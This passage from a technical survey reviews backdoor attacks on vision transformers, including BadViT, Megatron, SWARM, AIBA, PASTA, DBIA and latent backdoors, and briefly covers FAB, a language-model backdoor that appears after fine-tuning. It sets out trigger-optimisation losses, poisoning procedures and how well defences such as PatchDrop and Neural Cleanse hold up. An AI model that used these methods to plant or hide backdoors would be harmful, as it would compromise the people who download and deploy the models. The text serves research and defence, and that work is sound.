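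The main experiments also assume an unusual victim, who fine-tunes an ImageNet model on ImageNet again. In a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues used the ImageNet trigger on a collection of cat and dog photographs and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small pictures in ten classes. For each dataset, they replaced DeiT-T's classification layer, poisoned 10% of the new data and fine-tuned for two passes. The attack succeeded on every triggered image in all three datasets, which shows that the trigger still attracts attention on new kinds of pictures. Because the poisoned images were in the new data, the test doesn't show that a backdoor already in the checkpoint would survive fine-tuning.

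### BadViT against three defences

Yuan and colleagues tested PatchDrop, Doan and colleagues' detector, on 500 clean and 500 triggered images, but the results are hard to interpret. For each setting, their table gives a true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, and a true negative rate (TNR). TNR normally means the share of clean images that the detector doesn't flag, but Yuan and colleagues read it as the share of clean images that it does flag.

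With 100 trials that each remove 1% of the image, both rates are 99.60%. PatchDrop would be almost perfect under the usual meaning of TNR, but useless under Yuan and colleagues' reading, because it would flag nearly every image. The confusion may come from the original paper, in which Doan and colleagues define TNR in the usual way in the text but call it the "clean-sample mis-detection rate" in a figure caption.

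The numbers fit Yuan and colleagues' reading better. The two rates differ by less than five points in all twelve settings, as expected if the detector couldn't tell clean images from triggered ones. Under the usual meaning, the detector would be almost perfect when removing 1% of the image but wrong on more than four-fifths of all images when removing 10%, which is hard to explain. Yuan and colleagues' reading has a problem too, because Doan and colleagues set the limit so that only about a tenth of clean images exceed it, and a detector adjusted this way should not flag 99.6% of them. Yuan and colleagues may have set the limit differently.

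Under either reading, PatchDrop fails against BadViT when it removes 10% of the patches, the setting that gave Doan and colleagues their most consistent results against BadNets. In Yuan and colleagues' test at that setting, it caught only 12% to 15% of BadViT's triggered images, according to the TPR column, whose meaning is not in dispute. Whether PatchDrop works when it removes only 1% depends on the false alarm rate, which is unclear from the table.

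Another defence, Neural Cleanse, looks for a backdoor in the finished model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. A score above 2 signals a backdoor. The method detected both the white square on DeiT-T, which scored 2.74, and BadViT, which scored 2.56, but for BadViT it identified the wrong class as the target. The pattern it found for that class had a size of 11, compared with 332 for the real target. This result would alert a defender to the backdoor but might lead them to repair the wrong class. The test covered only 40 of the 1,000 classes, including the target.

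Yuan and colleagues also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes some of the model's neurons and then fine-tunes what is left. They conclude that it is not effective against BadViT, but their results are less clear. Pruning alone failed, since removing 77% of the neurons in the pruned layers lowered the attack success rate to 19% but also lowered clean accuracy to 17%. After 14 passes of fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.17% and clean accuracy had recovered to 68.7%, about three points below the original model's 72.0%. Some defenders would accept that loss of accuracy to remove the backdoor.

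### Megatron: clean-label poison for ViTs

BadViT's main version labels thousands of ordinary photographs as bullfrogs, so a victim can defeat it by checking or replacing the labels. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a clean-label attack for ViTs. It builds on the hidden-trigger attack, which used a random trigger, but optimises the trigger before making the poisoned images.

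The attacker does this on a surrogate, which is a ViT that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's model. The trigger has to lower the sum of two losses. The latent loss compares an image u of the target class with a source image s that carries the trigger:

‖A(u) − A(s)‖²

Here A is the output of the surrogate's last attention layer. Lowering this loss makes A for a triggered image similar to A for images of the target class, even before any poisoning.

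The attention diffusion loss controls which part of the image leads to the target label. Let rᵢ be the importance of token i for the target class, which Gong and colleagues calculate from the attention weights and their effect on the target class's score. Let D be a region that contains the trigger and may be somewhat larger. The loss is

Σ (1 − rᵢ) for tokens inside D, plus Σ rᵢ for tokens outside D

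so it is low when the tokens in and around the trigger are important and the rest are not. BadViT's loss increases the attention paid to the trigger, whatever the model concludes from it. Megatron's increases only attention that counts towards the target class. When the gradients of the two losses point in conflicting directions, the method adjusts them so that progress on one undoes less of the progress on the other.

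Next, the attacker divides the trigger into eight parts and makes eight fainter versions of it, each showing one part at 50% strength and the others at 10%. Any of the eight can activate the backdoor later. To make the poisoned images, the attacker slightly adjusts target-class photographs, as in the hidden-trigger attack, until their features match those of source images with one of the faint triggers.

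Gong and colleagues compared different ways of choosing the trigger. The values are attack success rates on images from one source class:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 48.9% |
| Latent loss only | 92.7% | 93.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Both losses | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Most of the gain comes from the latent loss. The attention diffusion loss adds three to seven points here, but its true contribution is uncertain. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues varied the weight of the attention diffusion loss. A weight of zero should be the same as using the latent loss alone, but the success rate was 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on GTSRB, compared with 92.7% and 93.1% for the latent loss alone. Either the results vary a lot between runs or the two experiments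 differ in some other way.

Gong and colleagues also ran the ordinary hidden-trigger attack for comparison, and it succeeded on 78% to 87% of images. WaNet succeeded on less than 20% in their runs, even though Doan and colleagues had reported over 98% on ViTs. This gap suggests that the comparison depends heavily on each attack's setup. Making Megatron's images for CIFAR-10 took 1.7 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for the hidden-trigger attack.

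### What Megatron's attacker needs

In Megatron's threat model, the attacker only supplies images, doesn't control the labels or the training, and doesn't know the victim's architecture, training method or defences. BadViT requires the attacker to know much more. In the experiments, the attacker's surrogate model was a ViT-Base and the victim usually used a DeiT. When the victim used a smaller ViT or CaiT, the success rate ranged from 79% to 92%, compared with about 96% for DeiT.

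The attacker still needs to know a good deal about the task. Gong and colleagues trained each surrogate on the same dataset as the victim, so they didn't test an attacker who has to use different images. The victims' models were all ViTs or close relatives. The results therefore cover an attacker who doesn't know which ViT the victim uses, but not one who knows nothing about the model or its data.

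The number of poisoned images is harder to establish. Gong and colleagues report that raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% increased the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.0% to 96.6% on TinyImageNet. They define the poisoning rate as the share of all training images. But a clean-label attack can only alter images of the target class, which on TinyImageNet has 500 of the 100,000 images, or 0.5%. A rate of 10% would mean 10,000 poisoned images, 20 times as many as the class contains. The attacker could reach that number only by adding many altered copies of each photograph, which would make the class conspicuously large. If the rates are instead shares of the target class, 10% is just 50 images on TinyImageNet and 500 on CIFAR-10, so the attack would need far less poisoned data.

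### Comparison with BadViT's own clean-label test

Gong and colleagues describe BadViT as an attack that needs wrong labels, and they left it out of their comparison because its code was not public. However, Yuan and colleagues had also tried their trigger without changing any labels. They pasted it on images of the target class in the three smaller datasets and fine-tuned DeiT-T. At a stated poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 99.96% of triggered images for cats and dogs, 95.71% for CIFAR-10 and 96.39% for STL-10. At 30%, it succeeded on more than 99% for all three datasets.

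These rates appear to be shares of the target class. At a rate of 100%, clean accuracy fell by about 50 points on the two-class dataset and about 10 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. This would happen if every training image of the target class carried the trigger and the model could no longer recognise the class without it. A rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 would then be 500 images, or 1% of the training set.

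The optimised trigger probably also explains why the test worked so well. In a clean-label attack, the model can usually predict the label from the object in the picture, so it doesn't need to learn the trigger. If the trigger takes most of the attention, the object contributes less to the class token, and the model has to rely more on the trigger.

| | BadViT | BadViT with unchanged labels | Megatron |
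|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned images | wrong | correct | correct |
| Trigger in the training images | visible | visible | hidden |
| Model the attacker needs | the victim's checkpoint | the victim's checkpoint | a surrogate ViT |
| CIFAR-10 success at a stated rate of 10% | 100% | 95.7% | 94.5% |

The similar success rates in the last row don't show that the two clean-label attacks are equally strong, since the rates may mean different things and the attackers know different amounts. BadViT's version is simpler and works on images from any class, but every poisoned image has a mosaic in its corner. Megatron's poisoned images are much harder to spot. When Gong and colleagues showed 50 volunteers pairs of original and poisoned images, the volunteers identified about half of the poisoned images less than 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Megatron can also work on images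 from any class, and in a separate test of this, it succeeded on 94% to 99% of triggered images.

### Megatron against defences

The masking defence of Subramanya and colleagues worked well against the ordinary hidden-trigger attack on ViT-Base, but it reduced Megatron's success rate only from 95% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 90% to 71% on TinyImageNet. Gong and colleagues think this is because the attention diffusion loss increases the importance of a whole region around the trigger, so the defence's black square often covers a neighbouring area instead of the trigger itself.

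Dropping and shuffling patches was even less effective against the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed at about 95%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.1%. On GTSRB, the success rate fell from 91% to 81%. Gong and colleagues also tried SAGE, a method that repairs a finished model by making the attention in its deeper layers match that in its earlier ones. The attack still succeeded on 74% to 91% of images.

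Gong and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, using defences that others had developed for different attacks. They suggest that it would be better to compare the features of new training images with those of images known to be clean. This targets a weakness that the attack can't easily avoid, because a poisoned image looks like its label to a person, but its features must resemble those of another class for the backdoor to form. However, the defender needs a large set of trusted images for the comparison, and would otherwise reject many harmless ones.

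## SWARM and AIBA: the attacker runs the training

In SWARM and AIBA, the attacker runs the training, unlike in BadViT and Megatron, where the attacker chooses the poisoned images but can't control how the victim trains the model. Running the training lets the attacker add terms to the loss, freeze some parameters while updating others, and keep changing the trigger as the model learns. PASTA, a 2026 attack, uses the same kind of control to make a faint trigger work almost anywhere in the image.

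### Visual prompting

SWARM exploits visual prompting, a way to adapt a ViT to a new task with little extra storage. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so someone with 24 tasks has to store 24 copies of the model. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) freezes the pretrained weights and adds a few learned tokens, called prompts, to the tokens that represent the image. Training changes only the prompts and a new classification layer.

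With 50 prompts, a ViT-Base processes 247 tokens instead of 197. The prompts are the same for every image, but the other tokens attend to them, so the prompts can steer the frozen model towards features that matter for the new task. Each prompt has 768 learned numbers, so 50 prompts add 38,400, or 0.04% of the model's 86 million weights.

The simplest version, which adds prompts only at the first layer, averaged 76.8% accuracy on seven sets of ordinary photographs, compared with 75.9% for full fine-tuning. On four specialised tasks, such as medical and satellite images, it averaged 79.7%, compared with 83.4% for full fine-tuning. A version with new prompts at every layer beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks.

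Learning good prompts still takes computation and some skill, so users may leave it to an outside service. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) describes a service that trains a prompt and returns it to the user, and shows that a malicious service can hide a backdoor in the prompt. The prompt is a pattern of pixels that the user adds to each image. In SWARM, the service keeps the prompts and runs the model, and the user only sends images.

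### SWARM's switch token and its three losses

In *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) assume that the cloud service is malicious. The user gives it a small labeled dataset and perhaps a pretrained ViT. The service trains 50 ordinary prompts and one extra prompt, called the switch token. Without the switch token, the model classifies every image normally, even one with the trigger. When the service attaches the token, the model assigns triggered images to the target class and still classifies other images correctly.

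The trigger δ is a faint noise pattern over the whole image that changes no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255. Let P be the ordinary prompts, S the switch token, x an image with the correct label y, and t the target class. L is the usual classification loss. For the model without the switch token, the clean loss is

L(P, x, y) + L(P, x + δ, y)

The second term is unusual for a backdoor attack, because it trains the model to label triggered images correctly. For the model with the switch token, the backdoor loss is

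L(P, S, x, y) + L(P, S, x + δ, t)

This is the ordinary backdoor objective, with equal weight on clean and triggered images. The third term limits the switch token's side effects. With F for the features that the model passes to its classification layer, it is

‖F(P, x) − F(P, S, x)‖

so it is small when attaching the switch token hardly changes the features of a clean image. Yang and colleagues give this term a weight of 100. Each training step then has two parts:

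1. Leave out the switch token, compute the clean loss, and update the ordinary prompts and the trigger.
2. Freeze the ordinary prompts, attach the switch token, compute the other two losses, and update the switch token and the trigger.

The trigger must be harmless without the switch token and effective with it. A fixed pattern does this poorly. When Yang and colleagues used random noise as the trigger on CIFAR-100 and trained only the tokens, clean accuracy with the switch attached was 28.2%, compared with 76.4% for the full method.

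The switch token is just as necessary, because the two losses use different target labels for the same triggered image and a model without a switch can't output both. Without the token, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 36.6% and the attack success rate to 66.4%. With only the third term left out, the attack still succeeded on 98.1% of images, but clean accuracy with the switch attached fell to 69.8%, which a user might notice.

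An attacker who can only supply images cannot carry out SWARM, because images cannot make the victim's code add a 51st token, freeze the other 50 and train the same picture towards two labels. SWARM is therefore training manipulation, even though it uses triggered images throughout.

### What the user can check

A user can test only the model without the switch token. This model was trained to ignore the trigger, so the test cannot reveal a backdoor even if the user happens to try the right pattern. Across 17 tasks, its accuracy averaged 61.5% on clean images and 60.8% on triggered ones. The largest gap was on the driving dataset KITTI, where the trigger lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 62.6%, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this drop.

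Yang and colleagues also ran several detectors on the model without the switch token. One of them, Scale-Up, multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, as it often does for triggered images. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, Scale-Up averaged 0.49 and Doan and colleagues' patch-processing method scored 0.50. These results follow almost directly from the design, because the backdoor is inactive without the token. They don't show whether the same detectors would catch triggered images while the switch is on. Yang and colleagues reply that defences require computation, so users can't run them all the time.

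SWARM's clean-up tests are more informative. The user retrained the prompts on 1,000 extra clean images, and the old switch token was then attached to the changed prompts. The attack still succeeded on at least 95.9% of triggered images in all four datasets tested. The user can retrain only the prompts in the running model, not the switch token, which the service stores separately.

### SWARM's results and its baselines

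The 17 tasks come from VTAB-1k, a collection that provides 1,000 training images per task. Yang and colleagues trained on 800 of them and kept 200 for validation. They compared SWARM with BadNets, WaNet and three other attacks, and let each attack train only prompts. Blended mixes a faint white square into the image. ISSBA uses a separate network to hide a short code in each picture, so the trigger differs from image to image. TUAP optimises its trigger, as SWARM does, but has no switch. The averages were:

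| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | – |
| BadNets | 52.6% | 88.5% |
| Blended | 51.8% | 84.8% |
| WaNet | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| ISSBA | 55.2% | 96.3% |
| TUAP | 57.3% | 92.4% |
| SWARM, switch on | 60.0% | 97.9% |

SWARM's success rate was above 95% on every task. It also reached about 97% on CIFAR-100 with two other pretrained models, a Swin Transformer and a convolutional network.

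SWARM's lead over the simpler attacks in the table is less meaningful than it looks, because the training conditions differed. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and ISSBA, but trained SWARM on as many triggered images as clean ones and added a loss to protect clean accuracy. The comparison with TUAP, which also optimises its trigger, better shows what the rest of SWARM's method adds. SWARM's success rate is 5.5 points higher than TUAP's, and its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher.

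### How AIBA places and trains its trigger

BadViT's trigger attracts so much attention that a heat map can reveal it. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) proposes AIBA, which puts the trigger where the model's attention is already high. For each image, AIBA uses Attention Rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers, to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. It then selects the 24 patches with the highest values, about 12% of the image.

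The trigger φ is a single pattern the size of one patch. The attacker adds it to all 24 patches and limits each change to 4 steps out of 255. With M(x) as a mask that is 1 in the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

T(x) = x + M(x) · φ

Unlike BadViT, AIBA doesn't optimise the trigger to draw attention. It adjusts φ only to lower the backdoor loss, which measures how far the model is from giving triggered images the target label. The weights θ and the trigger φ then depend on each other:

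choose θ to minimise a · L_clean(θ) + b · L_backdoor(θ, φ),
where φ minimises L_backdoor(θ, φ)

Solving the second problem completely after every change to θ would take far too long. Wang and colleagues instead alternate within each batch of 64 images:

1. Take some of the images as poison and add the current trigger to their most-attended patches.
2. Freeze the weights, move the trigger one step in the direction that lowers the backdoor loss, and undo any change beyond the limit.
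3. Freeze the trigger and update the weights with both losses.
4. Go to the next batch with the new trigger and the new weights.

They make one pass through the data with a poisoning rate of 10%. On ImageNet, the trigger and the weights each change about 20,000 times.

On the base version of DeiT with ImageNet, the results were as follows. The last column gives the total difference between the attention maps of clean and triggered images, so lower numbers are harder to notice:

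| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Attention change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.80% | – | – |
| BadNets | 80.42% | 96.03% | 0.091 |
| WaNet | 80.33% | 93.84% | 0.011 |
| BadViT | 81.04% | 99.76% | 0.417 |
| AIBA | 81.54% | 99.97% | 0.078 |

By one measure, AIBA changed the attention map much less than BadViT did, and WaNet changed it even less. But WaNet did worse than AIBA on two other measures, which compare the maps as images. AIBA's success rate was above 99.9% on ViT-Base and two smaller DeiTs, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It was 99.82% when the trigger could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255.

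An extension of Subramanya and colleagues' defence masks the patches that receive the most attention. With eight patches masked, the attack still succeeded on 99.3% of images. Masking 16 reduced the success rate to 85.2% and clean accuracy to 77.5%. But the trigger fills 24 patches, so even the largest mask tested left at least eight trigger patches visible.

### Why AIBA's images can't be prepared in advance

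An attacker who supplies a fixed set of altered images has to finish the trigger before the victim starts training. In AIBA, the trigger for each batch depends on the model's weights after the previous batch, so it keeps changing throughout training. Once the images are in someone else's dataset, the attacker can't see the victim's weights or replace the images between batches. Only the third step would remain, with a trigger that no longer adapts.

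Wang and colleagues argue that the alternation is necessary because the model can barely distinguish poisoned images from clean ones when the trigger is faint. Optimising the trigger first and training the model afterwards could therefore leave the trigger stuck at a poor solution. This is plausible, but their main experiments don't include a run with a trigger fixed in advance, so they don't measure how much the alternation helps.

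The attacker could avoid the problem by running the whole alternation on a private copy of the model, keeping the final trigger, and releasing images that contain it. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) does something similar for models that learn from unlabeled pictures. It repeatedly trains a surrogate model on poisoned data and adjusts the trigger to suit that model. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trains a trigger generator together with the target model, then describes a simpler variant in which the attacker can only poison the data.

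Such a version of AIBA would count as data poisoning if the victim's own training formed the backdoor. It might well work, since BadViT's faint version had the same limit of 4 steps and needed only ordinary training. A faint trigger therefore doesn't require control of the training, although AIBA's procedure does.

### PASTA: a trigger that works in any patch

AIBA's attacker has to find the most-attended patches of every image before adding the trigger. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) wanted a trigger that works in any patch the attacker chooses. They had noticed that a ViT often responds to a trigger outside the patch where it learned it. They trained a ViT with a trigger in the centre of the image, then tested the trigger in each of the 196 patches. A pattern that replaced the patch's pixels succeeded on 99.3% of images on average, and a fainter one added to the pixels succeeded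 on 79.8%. On a small convolutional network, the average was about 10%.

They attribute the difference to attention, but the two tests weren't equivalent. They moved the trigger one pixel at a time on the convolutional network but 16 pixels at a time on the ViT, so that it always filled a whole patch. Gu, Tresp and Qin had found that adversarial patterns on a ViT remain much more effective after a shift of 16 pixels than after a shift of one. PASTA's trigger may therefore work in any patch but not at every pixel position.

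Fainter triggers spread less well to other patches. The average success rate was 67.0% at half the faint pattern's strength and 98.9% at four times its strength. Alternating the trigger between two positions during training usually helped. PASTA therefore puts the trigger in one of nine patches in each poisoned image. Five are in the central part of the image, and the four in the corners are used less often because training there spreads to few other patches.

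The threat model settles how to classify the attack. PASTA's attacker is a malicious model provider with complete control over the architecture, the weights and the training, who then publishes the model for others to download. The paper reports poisoning rates of 1% to 2%, but the method is training manipulation. It alternates between two tasks:

1. With the model fixed, adjust the trigger to make the backdoor work, to keep the trigger faint, and to keep the attention map of a triggered image close to that of the clean original.
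2. With the trigger fixed, train the model to classify clean images correctly and triggered ones as the target class, again with a penalty for differences in attention.

In each of 20 rounds, the attacker makes three passes for the trigger, using 5% of the training data, and five passes for the model. On ImageNet with the tiny ViT, this took about 23 hours on one graphics card. The main results are for ViT-Base:

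| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy with PASTA | Success rate, average over all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.34% | 73.38% | 97.70% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 96.80% | 96.00% | 98.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.07% | 97.59% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.65% | 90.95% | 99.99% |

Liu, Qiao and colleagues write that accuracy fell by at most 2.96 points, but the ImageNet figures in their own table differ by 3.96.

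They also compare PASTA's average of 99.13% with a combined average of about 45% for three earlier attacks, although one of the three, BadViT, reached at least 99.8% on every dataset. PASTA differs from BadViT in that its trigger is much fainter. On ImageNet, the distance between a clean and a triggered image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was 2.3 for PASTA and 208.6 for BadViT.

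Blurring the images also weakens the faint trigger. A 5-by-5-pixel blur cut the success rate of a single-patch trigger from 100% to about 1% on the ten ImageNet classes and to about 23% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Putting the trigger in ten patches raised the success rate after blurring to about 72% on CIFAR-10, but only to about 4% on the ImageNet classes.

### What control of the training adds, and who has it

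BadViT had already reached a 100% success rate with fixed images, without the attacker running the training. The main benefit of running it is that attackers can pursue goals they couldn't express through labeled images, such as SWARM's switch or PASTA's penalty on changes in attention. They can also stop training before clean accuracy suffers, whereas BadViT's attacker can't control how long training lasts.

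It is less clear that this control preserves accuracy better than poisoning does. In Wang and colleagues' table, AIBA's accuracy is half a point higher than BadViT's. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six datasets with 16 training images per class, and BadViT had the higher clean accuracy on four of them. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, BadViT scored 89.3% and AIBA 83.6%. SWARM scored only 57.1% there, but its results may not be comparable with the others. On three of the six datasets, its accuracy and success rate match those in Yang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues probably copied them from experiments with different training sets.

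AIBA and PASTA need a victim who downloads a finished model from the attacker. VIPER, proposed by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, only needs the victim to attach a small add-on to a clean ViT. The attacker publishes this add-on, advertised as improving accuracy, after training it together with a faint trigger. The add-on is a network that generates prompts for each image, an approach that the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) lists among the legitimate forms of visual prompting. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 86.2% to 91.4%, which gives the victim a real reason to install it, and the backdoor worked on every triggered image.

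SWARM's attacker needs the most access, because they must attach the switch token while the victim is using the model. An attacker with that much access could return false labels without a backdoor, but Yang and colleagues argue that a trigger saves the attacker from recognising the right moment in a complicated scene. Their example is a self-driving car whose model reacts to a trigger on the road. However, SWARM's trigger is faint noise over the entire image, so the attacker would also need a way to alter the camera's digital pictures.

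SWARM does not work on a user who learns the prompts without the service's help. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the backdoor in the pretrained model. The attacker alternates between learning a prompt, as the victim later will, and training the model so that the trigger works with that prompt. The attacker needs pictures similar to the victim's and has to get the victim to download the model, but does not have to run anything after that.

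## DBIA and Poison-then-Hide: backdoors in released models

In DBIA and Poison-then-Hide, the attacker takes a finished model, trains it a little further and releases it, without touching the victim's data. DBIA's backdoor works as soon as someone downloads the model, while Poison-then-Hide's appears only after the victim has fine-tuned the model on clean images.

Both attacks still need training images, and the attacker may not have the model's original training data or the images the victim will use. The attacker therefore relies on surrogate data, meaning images from another source.

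### How DBIA adds a backdoor

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *DBIA*, describe what they believe was the first study of backdoor attacks on image Transformers. Their example is an insider at a website for sharing models, who takes a well-trained ViT, adds a backdoor and puts the model back. The insider has the weights but no training images and not much computing power. The attack has four steps:

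1. Collect surrogate images. The experiments used 2,000.
2. Optimise a trigger that draws as much of the model's attention as possible.
3. Paste the trigger on every surrogate image and label them all with the target class.
4. Fine-tune a small set of neurons on these images until the backdoor works on more than 99% of them.

The trigger is a square of 48 by 48 pixels, which has the same area as nine patches. In simplified notation, the attacker changes its pixels to minimise

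Σ (A(T(x)) − G)²

where the sum runs over the surrogate images, A(T(x)) is the attention map of the model's last layer for an image with the trigger, and G is the map the attacker wants, with 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. BadViT later used a similar idea, but its attacker leaves the training to the victim. In DBIA, the trigger also has to protect the model's accuracy. If the model ignores the background, training on unrelated pictures should do less damage to what it knows about ordinary ones.

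The fourth step could easily ruin the model, because every training image has the trigger and the same label. DBIA therefore lacks the clean-image term of the usual backdoor objective. Without limits on its training, the model could learn to classify every image as a matchstick, the target class in the ImageNet experiments.

Lv and colleagues prevent this by restricting what the training can change. They choose the neurons with the largest sum of absolute weights in the linear layers after the last attention calculation, and freeze the rest of the model. These neurons hold at most 5.9% of the weights. No weight may change by more than twice its original size, so a weight of 0.1 must end up between −0.1 and 0.3.

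### DBIA's results and cost

Lv and colleagues attacked ViT, DeiT and Swin Transformer. They used CIFAR-10 images as surrogates for the ImageNet models. For the CIFAR-10 models, they used only CIFAR-100 images that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on surrogate images | Success on the task's own images | Injection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
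| ViT, ImageNet | 80.90% | 78.75% | 99.98% | 79.25% | 449 s |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 82.72% | 81.57% | 100% | 97.38% | 16 s |
| Swin, ImageNet | 82.36% | 81.10% | 99.15% | 98.20% | 60 s |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 99.35% | 96.64% | 100% | 99.94% | 157 s |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 97.82% | 96.12% | 100% | 99.90% | 4 s |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 98.40% | 95.52% | 99.06% | 73.37% | 195 s |

The attack worked on most of the task's own images for all six models, but its success rate was below 80% for two of them. An attacker without any of those images wouldn't know this, because the success rate on surrogate images was above 99% for every model. Clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, this meant the ViT made more than five times as many errors.

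Lv and colleagues think DeiT was the fastest to attack because its trigger received the most attention, about 15 times as much as the background on ImageNet. But attention doesn't predict the success rate. The trigger for Swin received 1.4 times as much attention as the background and succeeded on 98% of ImageNet pictures, while the trigger for ViT received 7.2 times as much and succeeded on 79%.

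The attack is faster than earlier attacks that don't need the original data. One of these, Trojaning Attack, reconstructs a training image for each class from the model itself and then fine-tunes all the weights. Lv and colleagues estimate that on one graphics card this would take about 23 hours for DeiT on ImageNet, compared with 166 seconds for DBIA. DBIA spares the attacker from finding the original data, but it is no faster than BadNets, which took 164 seconds.

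DBIA did much worse on convolutional networks, where it used heat maps in place of attention. On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on only 33.7% of images and lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 61.6%. Lv and colleagues think heat maps explain a convolutional network less well than attention explains a ViT. Unlike a heat map, attention is also part of the model's own calculation, so a trigger that changes it directly affects the result.

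### What "data-free" means

DBIA stands for "data-free backdoor injection attack", but the attacker uses 2,000 images. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by largely the same group, defines "data-free" as having no access to the training or test data. DBIA is therefore data-free only in the sense that it doesn't use the original data. Later attacks that calculate new weights directly need no training.

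DBIA's ImageNet experiments don't show that just any pictures will do. CIFAR-10 contains cats, frogs and aeroplanes, which are also in ImageNet. The 2023 paper tests this better, with a new method that adds a term for clean images. In simplified notation, with f for the original model and g for the backdoored one, the attacker minimises

L(g(x), f(x)) + b · L(g(T(x)), t)

over surrogate images x. The first term has no correct label, because a picture of a face has none among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It rewards the new model for giving the same output as the old one, whatever that output is. The attacker adjusts b during training, raising it when the backdoor lags behind and lowering it when the outputs drift apart.

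Lv, Yue and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ViT with real ImageNet pictures, with photographs of celebrities' faces, and with composites of four faces each. In all three cases, the attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered images and accuracy fell by less than one point. When they trained on the faces as in BadNets, without the first term, accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The surrogate images therefore don't have to resemble the task's images, but the attacker needs some way to preserve the model's accuracy on that task.

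They also found that the attack needs few images. When they removed 98% of a set of about 163,000 faces, keeping those that differed most from one another, the attack still succeeded on every triggered image, and the time it took fell from 72 hours to just over one hour.

DBIA is training manipulation by the test of whether altered images and the victim's own code are enough to plant the backdoor. The victim never trains on the surrogate dataset, and the attack depends on the attacker choosing which neurons to train and how far their weights can move. A victim who trained a whole model on 2,000 pictures labeled "matchstick" would probably get a useless model. Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe DBIA as using data poisoning, and Lv and colleagues themselves call the surrogate dataset "poisoned".

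### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning activates

DBIA's victim uses the downloaded model as it is. Fine-tuning it first may weaken the backdoor, though some backdoors survive. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports an average success rate of 94.2% after fine-tuning a backdoored encoder (a model without its final classification layer) on 30,000 clean pictures. However, a careful user could still find a backdoor that is already active when the model is released.

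Another approach keeps the backdoor inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), by Yao, Li and colleagues, introduced such an attack, the latent backdoor, for convolutional networks. Suppose the attacker wants a future American traffic-sign model to mistake other signs for stop signs. The attacker takes a model for German signs and trains it so that, at some internal layer, any picture with the trigger has nearly the same features as an American stop sign. The attacker then restores the original classification layer, which has no class for American stop signs, so a detector has no target label to examine.

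The victim downloads this model, freezes the early layers and trains the rest on clean American signs. The later layers learn to label stop-sign features as "stop sign", so they also give that label to pictures with the trigger. In one test, Yao and colleagues prepared the model with their own smartphone photographs of stop signs, and the attack succeeded on every triggered image. With only one photograph, it succeeded on an average of 67% of triggered images.

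This works because the layers that produce the matching features don't change. The attacker recommends in the model's documentation which layers to freeze, and the attack depends on the victim following that advice. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latent backdoor's success rate falls from 99% to zero when the victim fine-tunes every layer.

*Watch your steps* (2025), by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, describes FAB, an attack on language models that doesn't need frozen layers. During training, the attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the unwanted behaviour appears after the victim fine-tunes the model. In the paper's tests, the behaviour never appeared without this simulation. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation takes a lot of computation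 and that the tests covered only models of up to 3 billion weights.

### The three stages of Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues wanted an attack on image encoders that works when the victim fine-tunes every layer and the new task is very different from the original. Their attacker can't change the victim's data or code, but knows what kind of task the victim plans. For example, an attacker who expects the encoder to be used in a pneumonia detector could collect public chest X-rays as surrogate data.

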